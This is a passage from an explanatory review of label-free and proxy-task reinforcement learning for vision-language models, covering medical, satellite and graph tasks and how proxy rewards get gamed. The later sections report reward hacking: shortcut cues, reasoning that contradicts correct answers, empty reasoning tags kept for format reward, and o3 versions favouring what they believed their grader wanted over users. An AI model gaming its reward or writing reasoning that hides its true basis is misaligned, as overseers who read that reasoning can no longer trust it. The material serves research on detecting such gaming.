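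Votes don't work for open-ended writing, where every answer is different. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, instead use a second model, the verifier, to score each token:

reward for a token = ln(probability the verifier gives that token)

A token scores −0.69 if the verifier assigns it a probability of 50%, and −3.00 if the verifier assigns it 5%. Training therefore favors text that has a high probability under the verifier.

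They trained six small models, each with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each model's responses to 805 prompts with those of its untrained version. The trained models won 52.5% to 71.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The standard error is up to 1.8 points, so the lowest result could be due to chance.

When Qwen2.5-0.5B served as its own verifier, the trained model won 63.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the best verifier from another family and 55.8% for one with random weights. The paper also reports 58.0% for a reward based on the model's own low entropy, but according to its limitations section, the researchers didn't run this method.

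Unsurprising text can be false. Before training, a Llama model asked who first sang lead for the rock band Starship answered that it had no information. After training, it answered that it couldn't find a band with that name, but then gave a founding date and a singer for it. Gorbett and Shirazi also warn that long training might make a model imitate the verifier's style, but they didn't test this.

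### A fixed answer or a relevant question

In proxy tasks like those of Guo and colleagues, a mistake can't become the label, however often the model repeats it. Suppose a program rotates a chest X-ray by 90 degrees, and ten of a model's 16 answers are 180 degrees. The scorer gives those ten a reward of 0, and the six correct answers get an advantage of 1.29. The reward also measures the model's accuracy on the proxy question, whereas a majority-vote reward can rise while accuracy falls.

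With majority vote, the developer can train the model on questions about pneumonia directly instead of relying on transfer from the rotation task. But if the model usually misses a certain kind of case, training will teach it to miss that kind more consistently. EvoVid, the video method described earlier, combines the two kinds of reward.

None of the proxy-task or intrinsic-reward studies described so far compares the two on the same model, data and target tests. In the closest experiment, He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to arithmetic puzzles. This worked better than a confidence reward, and they count it as external because checking the arithmetic is easy. But the model still judged its own answers, and the puzzles were the target task rather than a proxy.

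Xie and colleagues' image puzzles raised ThinkLite-VL's score on the MathVision benchmark by 5.3 points. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, majority vote on multimodal questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MathVision score by 0.7 points with one training set and lowered it by 9.3 with another. These figures can't show which kind of reward is better, because the starting models, training data and test set-ups all differed. A fair comparison would use the same model, unlabelled images and number of sampled answers for both methods, and would have to run for well over 1,000 steps to show whether the proxy task avoids the later collapse.

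## Specialist fields and the use of a few expert labels

Proxy tasks should be most useful in fields like medicine, where hospitals hold far more scans than experts have time to label, but direct tests there are still uncommon. Many projects on medical scans use unlabelled data only for pre-training, and reinforcement learning in medicine usually relies on expert answers.

### Medical scans

Pre-training on medical scans already uses image puzzles. *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (Simionescu, 2025) covers 3D jigsaws, ordering scan slices, and predicting rotation. Developers then use labels to adapt the pre-trained network to a clinical task. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (Niu, Wu et al., 2026) describes this sequence as the typical route to a general-purpose imaging model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho,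 Abdullah et al., 2025) reports that this adaptation can work with few labels.

In medical reinforcement learning, the reward usually measures performance on the target task itself. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes rewards based on the abnormalities labelled on each X-ray. In *MedLoc-R1*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) reward a model for drawing a box that overlaps a region already marked in the dataset. Whole groups of boxes scored 0 on small, blurred lesions, so the team first required an overlap of only 0.3 and raised it towards 0.8 as the model improved. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) presents a method that needs no marked regions, but its main signal is still whether the final answer is correct.

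Some medical rewards use answers that are already in the records. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), a model earns part of its reward by predicting how long patients with liver cancer survived. For patients still alive at last contact, the reward penalizes only predictions earlier than that date. No expert has to label the survival time, but doctors want to predict survival itself, so this isn't a proxy task. *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) combines outcome rewards with a reward for attending to the same parts of a patient's record as specialized prediction models. In *MedGR²*, Zhi, Guo and Li (2025) generate new medical data and train a reward model alongside it, so their reward is an estimate.

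Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Med-Scout*, tested proxy tasks on medical scans directly. They made 108,000 questions from unlabelled CT scans, MRI scans and chest X-rays, and kept 10,800 of them for testing. The questions cover three tasks:

- The program cuts three pieces out of a scan, each covering 20% or 6.25% of its area. The model gives the size and position of each piece.
- The program shuffles the four quarters of a scan, and the model restores their order.
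- The program replaces one patch in a 4×4 grid with a patch from a neighbouring slice or, for X-rays, from a similar X-ray. The model finds the replacement.

All three tasks give partial credit. In the third, the reward falls as the chosen patch gets farther from the right one. The replacement is always near the centre, so a model that learned this could guess its position more often than one time in 16, or one time in four if the program uses only the middle four patches.

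Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the held-out proxy questions rose from 39.7 to 83.6. The table shows the scores on six external medical question sets before and after training. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu are specialised medical models.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Lingshu-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet-VQA | 41.5 → 45.7 | 41.6 → 45.3 | 48.8 → 52.1 | 61.2 → 64.0 |
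| VQA-RAD | 59.9 → 62.9 | 63.2 → 65.8 | 67.0 → 70.1 | 68.9 → 71.0 |
| SLAKE | 73.4 → 75.6 | 69.6 → 72.0 | 67.8 → 71.0 | 82.8 → 83.0 |
| PMC-VQA | 42.8 → 45.1 | 43.9 → 45.5 | 53.0 → 55.9 | 56.3 → 57.4 |
| OmniMedVQA | 45.5 → 48.8 | 42.9 → 46.0 | 75.0 → 75.4 | 81.4 → 81.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 27.0 → 27.7 | 30.4 → 30.8 | 22.4 → 22.7 | 27.4 → 28.0 |

All 24 scores rose, by 2.1 points on average. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 44 points on the proxy questions and an average of 2.3 points on the medical ones. The smallest gains were mostly on MedXpertQA, which requires expert knowledge that a model can't learn from jigsaws.

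The choice of starting model mattered more than the proxy training. Without proxy training, the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.7 on RadImageNet-VQA, about 10 points more than Qwen3-VL-8B scored with it.

Liu and colleagues also compared their medical tasks with two general-purpose methods, Jigsaw-R1 and ViCrit. Training Qwen3-VL-4B with Jigsaw-R1 lowered its average on the three radiology tests (the first three in the table) by 0.7 points, and ViCrit lowered it by 0.6. The medical tasks raised it by 2.5 points with all-or-nothing rewards and by about 3.1 with partial credit. The medical tasks also include a jigsaw, so their advantage probably comes from the other two tasks or from the training images. Only the 4B results can be compared, because the scores printed for the alternatives on the 8B model are copies of the 4B scores.

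The trained models also wrote reports closer to radiologists' own, with gains of 0.2 to 4.3 points on three similarity measures. These measures are a weak check on a diagnosis, since a report can match the reference almost word for word and still have "left" where the reference has "right".

### When a mirrored scan is not the same scan

A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side and makes a collapsed left lung look like a collapsed right lung. A doctor who relied on the mirrored X-ray might treat the healthy side.

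A proxy task can reward a model for ignoring this difference. In the contrastive task from Guo and colleagues, which asks whether two altered views show the same picture, one possible alteration is a horizontal flip, with a probability of 20%. If the program alters each view independently, exactly one of the two is mirrored in

2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

of the matching pairs. The correct answer for all of these is "same". That is mostly harmless for the everyday photographs Guo and colleagues used. With chest X-rays, nearly a third of the matching pairs would teach the model to treat left and right as interchangeable. The scorer would make no mistakes, because both views really did come from one X-ray.

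The simplest fix is to leave out the flip. A designer could instead ask the model whether a scan has been mirrored, which would reward attention to left and right. But some people are born with their organs mirrored, so their unaltered scans would look flipped. X-rays also often carry a letter marking the patient's left or right side, and a backwards letter would reveal the answer.

None of the three *Med-Scout* tasks involves mirroring the scan. Liu and colleagues tested the model on 800 chest X-ray reports and on copies in which they had reversed the words describing where the abnormalities were. Before training, the model gave the real and altered reports similar probabilities, but after training it gave the altered ones clearly lower probabilities.

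In another test, they took 200 scans on which a model had located a problem correctly, turned them upside down, and checked whether its description of the location changed. Qwen3-VL-8B adapted its description only 18% of the time, and the researchers count the rest as failures. But radiologists name locations by the patient's body, so a problem in the upper lung is still in the upper lung when the picture is upside down. Some of the "failures" may have been correct, depending on whether the question was about the picture or the patient.

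### Satellite and aerial images

In *GeoX* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model writes its own questions about unlabelled satellite and aerial images, each with a short program that computes the answer. For example, the program might give the phrase "cargo ship" to a segmentation model, which outlines the matching objects in an image of a harbour, and then count the outlines. The model being trained has to predict the count, infer the type of ship from the count, or reconstruct the program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

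The answer is only as good as the outlines. Suppose the harbour contains eight ships but the segmentation model finds seven. The reward for a count is

1 − (error ÷ expected count)

so an answer of 7 earns 1, while the true count of 8 earns 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86. Training would then favor the segmentation model's mistake.

The model also earns a reward for writing useful questions. The reward is 1 minus the average score of the attempts to answer, or 0 if they all fail, so it favors the hardest questions that the model can still sometimes answer. A question with an average score of 0.1 earns 0.9 and one with an average of 0.5 earns 0.5, although Ahn and colleagues say the reward is highest when the average is 0.5.

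| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RSVQA-HR | 35.9 → 47.6 | 43.8 → 47.1 |
| EarthVQA | 44.6 → 48.3 | 50.0 → 51.2 |
| GEOBench-VLM, spatial tasks | 26.2 → 27.4 | 42.1 → 43.3 |

The average gains are 5.5 points for LLaVA and 1.9 for Qwen. More than half of LLaVA's gain comes from questions about area on RSVQA-HR, where its accuracy rose from 2.7% to 40.3%. Without those questions, its average gain would be about 2.7 points. The low starting score may also mean that the model was not giving areas in the expected format.

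The other gains fit what the programs can compute. On EarthVQA's basic counting questions, LLaVA improved by 9.6 points and Qwen by 7.0. Qwen got worse at detecting events such as disasters, falling from 45.3 to 42.4. Ahn and colleagues note that the trained Qwen beat EarthDial, a specialist model fine-tuned on 11.1 million labelled examples, on two of the three benchmarks, but Qwen had already beaten it on both before this training.

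*RemoteZero* (2026) reports 71.29% accuracy on EarthReason, where a model has to find the region a question refers to. That is 3.18 points above the best model trained with labels. But its reward comes from a model's own check of the proposed region, so it risks reinforcing the model's mistakes, as majority voting does.

### Graphs

Guo and colleagues added a third graph task, naming an item's neighbours, to the two described earlier (restoring hidden descriptions and predicting links). In three of the six tests (Cora, PubMed and WikiCS), the models sorted research papers and web pages by topic, and in the other three they predicted links between products or between facts.

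| Model and training | Cora | PubMed | WikiCS | Products | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 21.80 | 64.26 | 30.50 | 7.93 | 26.30 | 29.80 | 30.09 |
| 3B, descriptions | 55.80 | 73.27 | 57.62 | 8.03 | 32.50 | 36.10 | 43.88 |
| 3B, neighbours | 39.00 | 74.37 | 50.84 | 12.65 | 36.10 | 36.60 | 41.59 |
| 3B, links | 31.30 | 71.97 | 55.93 | 4.91 | 46.50 | 41.10 | 41.95 |
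| 7B, untrained | 64.80 | 69.86 | 49.15 | 50.50 | 30.10 | 32.50 | 49.49 |
| 7B, descriptions | 63.80 | 59.55 | 54.23 | 51.30 | 37.00 | 32.70 | 49.76 |
| 7B, neighbours | 63.10 | 70.87 | 52.54 | 43.47 | 33.00 | 34.00 | 49.49 |
| 7B, links | 67.70 | 72.27 | 55.93 | 48.89 | 21.30 | 39.50 | 50.93 |

The best average gain was 13.8 points for the 3B model but only 1.4 for the 7B model. The paper gives the untrained 7B model's average as 57.73, which would mean that all three kinds of training lowered it, but the model's six scores average 49.49.

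Some of the 3B model's low scores may reflect unusable answers rather than a lack of skill with graphs. If the Products questions ask only whether two products are linked, guessing would score about 50%. The 3B model's 7.93% would then mean that most of its answers were unusable, and the 7B model's 50.50% would be no better than chance.

Guo and colleagues conclude that restoring descriptions helps more with sorting items, while the neighbour and link tasks help more with predicting links. The 3B results mostly fit this, but the 7B results mostly show the opposite. Link training gave the 7B model its best scores on all three sorting tests, and description training gave it the best scores on two of the three link tests. Link training also raised the FB15k-237 score by 20.2 points for the 3B model but lowered it by 8.8 for the 7B model. A proxy task that helped a small model may therefore not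 help a larger one.

### Choosing which cases to label

A developer who can afford a few expert labels could use them for training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a method that selects which questions to label as training proceeds and uses the model's majority vote as the answer to some of the other questions.

A label is most valuable where it would change the update most. Wang and colleagues measure this by computing each answer's advantage twice, once with the majority answer as the label and once with the correct label:

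gap = √(sum of squared differences between the two advantages)

Suppose a model again answers the summing question, whose correct answer is 5,050, sixteen times.

| Answers | Gap |
|---|---|
| 5,050 ten times, 4,950 six times | 0 |
| 4,950 ten times, 5,050 six times | 8.0 |
| 4,950 ten times, 5,050 once, five other wrong answers | 6.5 |
| 4,950 ten times, six other wrong answers | 4.0 |

In the first row, the vote is already right, so a label would add nothing. In the second, a label would reverse every advantage, as shown earlier. In the last, the correct label would make every reward 0, so the model would stop learning the wrong answer but wouldn't learn the right one.

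The developer can't compute the gap before buying the label, so CARE estimates it with two small classifiers. The first predicts whether the majority answer is right from signals such as the spread and length of the answers. CARE keeps the most reliable majority answers as labels. For the remaining questions, the second classifier predicts how many of the minority answers are right, which determines the gap. CARE sends the questions with the largest predicted gaps to experts for labeling and discards the rest.

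Wang and colleagues tested this on about 17,000 mathematics questions, with labels for 20% of them. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.89 | 14.72 | 25.39 |
| Majority vote only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| 20% labelled at random, votes for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20% labelled by true gap, votes for the rest | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 |
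| CARE, 20% labelled | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All labelled | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

For two of the three models, labelling a random 20% was no better than using no labels. CARE recovered 88% of the difference between voting alone and labelling everything for the 8B model, and 55% for the 4B model.

Much of CARE's advantage seems to come from discarding unreliable votes. It did better than choosing which questions to label by their true gap, a method no real developer could use, because that method kept every wrong vote on the other 80% of questions. Random labelling also improved when the researchers dropped the unlabelled questions. A developer with a few labels should therefore consider training on those alone before adding the model's own votes.

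These tests used mathematics and logic puzzles, which have stored answers that are available instantly. With medical scans, training would have to wait for a radiologist whenever CARE required labels. Wang and colleagues also define success by the best checkpoint in a run, and finding that checkpoint takes additional labelled cases.

### Training on eight examples

Rahman and colleagues went much further and trained models on only eight labelled questions, repeated in every update. They recorded the saturation step, the first update at which the average training reward reached 99% of its maximum. The last two columns show the gains up to that step:

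| Model | Training questions | Saturation step | MATH-500 | SCP-Hard (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | +29.7 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | +32.1 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mathematics | 55 | +10.8 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | +25.3 | +14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | +32.3 | +6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Science | 61 | +7.3 | +1.8 |

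The Llama model reached its maximum reward fastest and gained least. Rahman and colleagues found that models like this often gave the right answer after reasoning that didn't support it, which suggests that they had memorised the answers. Llama models needed at least 512 questions to generalise well. If the training reward levels off within about 100 updates, a developer should suspect memorisation and look for more labelled examples. Levelling off earlier doesn't always mean a smaller gain, since Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward levelled off before the mathematics-specialised model's, but it gained slightly more on MATH-500.

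Training on eight science questions raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH-500 score by 32.3 points, about as much as training on eight mathematics questions (32.1). The content of the questions can't have mattered much, so training probably brought out abilities the model already had. These gains therefore don't show that eight labels can teach a model a new field. If a model has never learned to recognise a rare tumour, for example, it has no such ability for training to bring out.

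The method also required more than eight labels, because the researchers drew the eight questions from a pool they had already filtered using the correct answers. If one question in four passed this filter, a developer would have to label about 32 questions to find eight.

Wrong labels are another danger. When Rahman and colleagues corrupted at least half of the labels, Llama's results on mathematics got worse, but its training reward rose much as it had with correct labels. A rising reward on a small labelled set therefore doesn't show that the labels are right.

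In remote sensing, *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a similar approach that uses a few labelled examples and no captions.

### Testing with 200 labelled cases

A developer who trains on proxy tasks alone can save all the expert labels for testing. Even then, a small test set can miss a useful improvement. Suppose a model is right on 70% of 200 labelled scans. The standard error is

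√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points either way. A 3-point gain is only six more correct answers, so it would be invisible. Larger sets help slowly:

| Labelled cases | 95% interval at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.4 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 points |

The gains in *Med-Scout* averaged 2.1 points, so a hospital testing a similar method on 200 of its own scans probably could not confirm a gain of that size.

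Testing both models on the same scans is more sensitive, because the developer can ignore the scans on which both are right or both are wrong. Suppose exactly one model is right on 30 of the 200 scans, the trained model on 18 and the other model on 12. The trained model is then ahead by six scans, or 3 percentage points. If the models were equally good, each of the 30 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 36% of the time (p ≈ 0.36). The trained model would have to be right on at least 21 of the 30 for p to fall below 0.05.

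The same 3-point lead can be stronger evidence if the models disagree less often:

| Only the trained model is right | Only the untrained model is right | p |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

If exactly one model is right on 15% of scans, as in the first row, a test needs about 1,300 scans for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows pneumonia, the developer can run both models on 1,300 unlabelled scans and ask the expert to label only the 195 or so on which they disagree. When the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so a label can't change the difference in their accuracy. Labelling the disagreements gives a much better comparison than labelling 200 random scans, at about the same cost. However, it doesn't measure either model's accuracy, and comparing a third model would require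 labels for any unlabelled scans on which its answer differs from theirs.

A small random set of scans may contain too few cases of a rare disease to measure how well a model detects it. If 5% of scans show the disease, a random set of 200 contains about ten cases. A model that detects seven of them could have a true detection rate between about 35% and 93%. The developer may therefore need to add known cases and report accuracy on them separately.

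Label errors can also make a gain look smaller. Phuntsho and colleagues note that radiologists may miss up to 30% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. Software extracted the labels from written reports for the NIH chest X-ray collection, one of two outside test sets in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025). If 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a true gain of 3 points will appear on average as 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 2.4 points, which takes even more cases to detect.

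## How proxy rewards are gamed

A scorer can reward a wrong answer. For example, a model that writes "1" for all nine tiles of a jigsaw may get credit for one of them. A scorer can also reward a right answer that the model reached through a shortcut instead of the skill the designer wanted to train. An exact check prevents only the first problem. If a program turns a photograph by 90 degrees and the model answers "90 degrees", the scorer gives full credit whether the model recognised a person lying sideways or only noticed that the picture was taller than it was wide.

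*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement-learning post-training, describes the idea behind verifiable rewards as "check the destination, skip the path". In a proxy task, however, the developer wants the model to practise a particular way of reaching the answer, and the scorer doesn't check how the model reached it.

### Colour fringes in the 2015 patch puzzles

Doersch and colleagues took precautions against shortcuts. They left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide, so that textures wouldn't continue from one patch to the next. They also randomly shifted each patch by up to 7 pixels, because long straight lines could still have shown how two patches fitted together.

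The network still learned another cue. When the researchers looked up which patches it treated as similar, some searches returned patches from the same part of other photographs, whatever they showed. This led them to the colour fringes described earlier, which reveal a patch's position because some lenses shrink one colour, usually green, slightly toward the centre of the picture.

To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the difference between green and magenta from every pixel. For a pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b, the calculation is

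k = (2g − r − b) ÷ 6

new pixel = (r + k, g − 2k, b + k)

The remedy turns a green pixel of (100, 160, 100) grey (120, 120, 120) but leaves an orange pixel of (200, 120, 40) unchanged. It raised the error to 0.321, so the network kept about 43% of its advantage over guessing the centre. Some of that remaining advantage may not be real, because picking the best 10% of images makes any predictor look better.

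The remedy also removes useful information, such as the green of grass. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposes blurring the colours while keeping the brightness sharp, which hides the fringes but preserves some of the colour.

Video tasks have had similar problems. The network in *SpeedNet* (2020) has to detect whether a clip has been sped up, and compression makes pixels flicker in ways that could reveal the answer. The researchers resized clips at random to between 64 and 336 pixels, which blurs the flicker and keeps the network from judging speed by how many pixels an object moves. They also found that putting the normal and sped-up versions of each clip in the same training batch made the network much less reliant on artificial cues.

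### Possible shortcuts in current tasks

There is much less direct evidence of shortcuts in vision-language models trained on proxy tasks. Models could plausibly exploit most of the cues below because of how the tasks work, but the studies that use these tasks don't test whether models do so.

| Cue | What it could reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Colour fringes | A patch's position | Shown in image networks in 2015 |
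| Shape of interlocking tabs | Which jigsaw pieces fit together | Shown in a model trained by supervised fine-tuning |
| Matching tile edges | Which tiles are neighbours | Plausible |
| Similar frames at clip boundaries | Which clip comes next | Plausible, partly blocked |
| Width and height after rotation | Whether the picture had a quarter turn | Plausible |
| Blank corners and resampling traces | The angle of rotation | Plausible, but absent with 90-degree steps |
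| Resemblance among answer options | The missing piece of a picture | Plausible |
| File metadata or visible clocks | The order of clips, or the original orientation | Plausible |
| Memorised text or pictures | The hidden part | Plausible |

The clearest recent case is the *JigShape* model described earlier, which relied mostly on the tabs. Wu and colleagues use straight-edged tiles with no gap between them, so a model could still compare the colours along the edges. Whether that counts as a shortcut depends on the target task. Close attention to edges might help a model find small details in a large picture, but it wouldn't teach the model where a cat's ear belongs.

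Wu and colleagues took more care with video, trimming 5% from each end of every clip. Their shortest videos last 24 seconds and are split into six 4-second clips. Trimming removes 0.2 seconds from each end, leaving a 0.4-second gap between neighbouring clips. If the model receives 12 evenly spaced frames from the remaining 3.6 seconds, those frames are about 0.33 seconds apart. The gap between clips is hardly larger than the gap between frames within a clip, and the proportions are the same for longer videos. Trimming prevents exact matches, but a model could still join clips by finding the most similar end frames. Wu and colleagues don't report a run without trimming, so the size of its effect is unknown.

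Rotation tasks that use only 90-degree steps, such as those of Xie et al. and Jeddi et al., avoid blank corners and resampling because each pixel moves to a new place. But a quarter turn makes a wide photograph tall. Unless the program crops pictures to squares, a model that compares only the pictures' shapes before and after rotation can narrow four angles to two and score 50% by guessing between them. Jeddi et al.'s rotation-trained model scored 70.8%, so shape alone can't explain its result.

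Smaller rotation steps would make the reward easier to game. With 45-degree steps, random guessing would score 12.5%, but the tilted outline of a rectangular photograph would narrow the answer to two angles. Cropping every picture to a circle would hide the outline. A 45-degree turn also blends neighbouring pixels, so the program would need to blur all the pictures equally to hide that trace.

Wrong options in a multiple-choice question can give away the right one. Doersch and colleagues rejected a task in which a network would detect a patch taken from another photograph, because differences in colour and lighting would make it trivial. Xie and colleagues take the three wrong options in their view-matching task from other photographs, but they also alter the colours and blur the views, which weakens this cue.

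When the wrong options are made by altering the right one, a model may be able to find the answer by comparing the options alone. In the fill-the-gap task from *Spatial-SSRL*, the wrong options are rotated or rescaled versions of the missing piece, so a model could learn to choose the upright option with the middle level of zoom without looking at the rest of the photograph.

File metadata is a smaller risk, because a vision-language model normally receives only the pixels. The model could read metadata if the program copied file names or recording times into the question, or if it worked as an agent with access to the files. Some videos also show the time on screen, such as the match clock in a football broadcast, which reveals the order of shuffled clips.

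Memory is harder to rule out, since a model that predicts the next word of a well-known proof may be recalling it. Jeddi and colleagues used photographs that the base models had already seen in earlier training, to help separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of new images. As a result, a model might remember a picture it has to reassemble.

### Right answers with contradictory reasoning

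A model's written reasoning can become less reliable for detecting shortcuts as training continues. In the Jigsaw-R1 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two-piece puzzles and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the model's reasoning agreed with its final answer. Over the course of training, the answers became more accurate, but the reasoning agreed with them less often.

In one example, the piece on the left shows a bowl of rice and the piece on the right shows vegetables. The model reasons that rice usually comes first on a meal tray, so the rice belongs on the left, where it already is. It then answers that the pieces should be swapped. Because this answer is correct, GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the mistaken argument about meal trays.

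InternVL2.5-2B stopped reasoning but kept using the reasoning tags. It wrote a sentence such as "2 is directly to the left of 1" between them, then gave the matching letter as its answer. This earned the full format reward, which required the tags but no reasoning. The trained model solved 99.3% of two-piece puzzles.

Jeddi and colleagues found a similar problem with larger jigsaws. Agreement between reasoning and answers, as judged by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, improved early in training, then declined while the puzzle reward kept rising. The judge also gave low scores to vague reasoning, so the decline may not mean that more responses contradicted themselves. The problem also occurs outside proxy tasks. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions but made the reasoning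 less consistent with the answers.

This matters to anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning. Suppose a model describes a shadow in the left lung and diagnoses pneumonia, but its answer depends on a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on X-rays. A radiologist who checks the description will find it sensible and may trust the diagnosis. Software that searches the reasoning for signs of cheating will find none.

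Researchers have tried rewarding consistency directly. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) gives a bonus to correct responses whose reasoning makes the answer more likely, as measured by a slowly updated copy of the model. When Jeddi and colleagues added this bonus to jigsaw training, the average score on six image benchmarks rose from 73.44 to 75.25. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) uses a language model as a judge. On seven spatial benchmarks, it reduced inconsistent reasoning from 26.1% to 1.7% and improved accuracy by 2% over standard GRPO.

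Both methods bring a model's estimate back into the reward, which proxy tasks were supposed to avoid. The answer-consistency paper instead uses a test that a program can check. It keeps the model's reasoning, reorders the options, and tests whether the model still picks the same one. This improved average scores over GRPO by 2.2 points on video reasoning and 1.5 on mathematics.

Even reasoning that is consistent with the answer may not have caused it, because a model could select an answer first and then write an argument to fit. A stronger test is to edit the reasoning so that it supports a different answer and see whether the model's answer changes.

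### When passing the check proves little

A check can also be exact but incomplete, meaning that every answer it rejects is wrong but it accepts some wrong answers too. Suppose a model has to write a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the only test is whether it returns 5,050 when n is 100. A program that always returns 5,050 passes, even though it is wrong for every other n.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verification. They measured how often answers from Qwen3-4B were wrong even though they had passed:

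| Benchmark | Check | Passing answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors | 46.3% | 12.5% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and basic constraints | 73.0% | 34.8% |

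For Qwen3-8B, between 19.7% and 77.5% of passing answers were wrong. A check can catch most errors and still produce a poor reward if the model is usually wrong. The TACO figures imply that only about 62 of every 1,000 answers were right. All 62 passed the tests, but so did about 113 of the 938 wrong answers. GRPO would reinforce those 113 as strongly as the right ones.

Xu and colleagues therefore train only on failures. Their method, NOPO, makes failed answers less likely, but reduces the pressure on an answer once it is less likely than it was under a reference model. It doesn't reinforce passing answers, but it uses their number to decide how much to learn from the group. For a group of 16 answers, the initial strength of the update is proportional to

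(number passed ÷ 16) × (number failed ÷ 16)

The training signal is largest when half the answers pass. If all 16 sampled answers fail, the model learns nothing, because none scored higher than the others.

The average chance of solving a problem in 16 attempts rose from 46.9% to 52.9% for Qwen3-4B with NOPO, compared with 48.9% for GRPO. But GRPO did much better when the model had only one attempt:

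| Training of Qwen3-4B | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 512 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 51.1% | 26.0% | 42.3% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 48.5% | 29.4% | 41.7% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 67.0% | 25.3% | 50.9% |

These scores count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. To benefit from 512 attempts, a user would have to recognise the right one, and no complete check is available in this setting.

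Most image and video puzzles don't need this method, because their scorers have the complete answer. It is more relevant to open-ended text, where a program can check a length limit or a required format but not whether the content is right.

A scorer's mistakes also matter more when the model can exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty scorers, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, but training stalls or collapses when the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the scorer marks as right. The identical sky tiles described earlier cause only random errors. A reward for answering "1" in every position is much more dangerous, because the model can collect it on every puzzle.

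A model may also learn to aim for whatever it believes its scorer rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with what they believed their grader wanted, over the wishes of users or developers. The study didn't test proxy tasks, so whether rotation or jigsaw training has this effect is unknown.

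### Tests that expose gaming

#### Removing the informative part

A developer can replace the pictures with blank ones and see how much of the score remains. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, did this during training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps on geometry questions with known answers, then tested every version with the real diagrams:

| What the model saw in training | Accuracy | Share of the full gain |
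|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.5% | — |
| Real diagrams | 41.3% | 100% |
| Text descriptions of the diagrams | 34.6% | 72% |
| No image | 31.2% | 57% |
| Grey canvases | 30.0% | 52% |

About half of the improvement therefore didn't require diagrams in training. Training the 7B model on grey canvases gave 78% of the gain. Learning to state an answer clearly can't fully explain this, because the 3B model trained on grey canvases still got 51% of the gain on questions where the untrained model had already given a readable answer.

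When Ye and colleagues replaced the diagrams with grey canvases at test time, even the model trained on real diagrams scored only 1.9 points above the untrained one. The trained models therefore used the diagrams during the test, but they had made much of their improvement without learning from them. A developer needs to remove the pictures at test time to tell whether a model uses them, and during training to tell whether it learned the skill from them.

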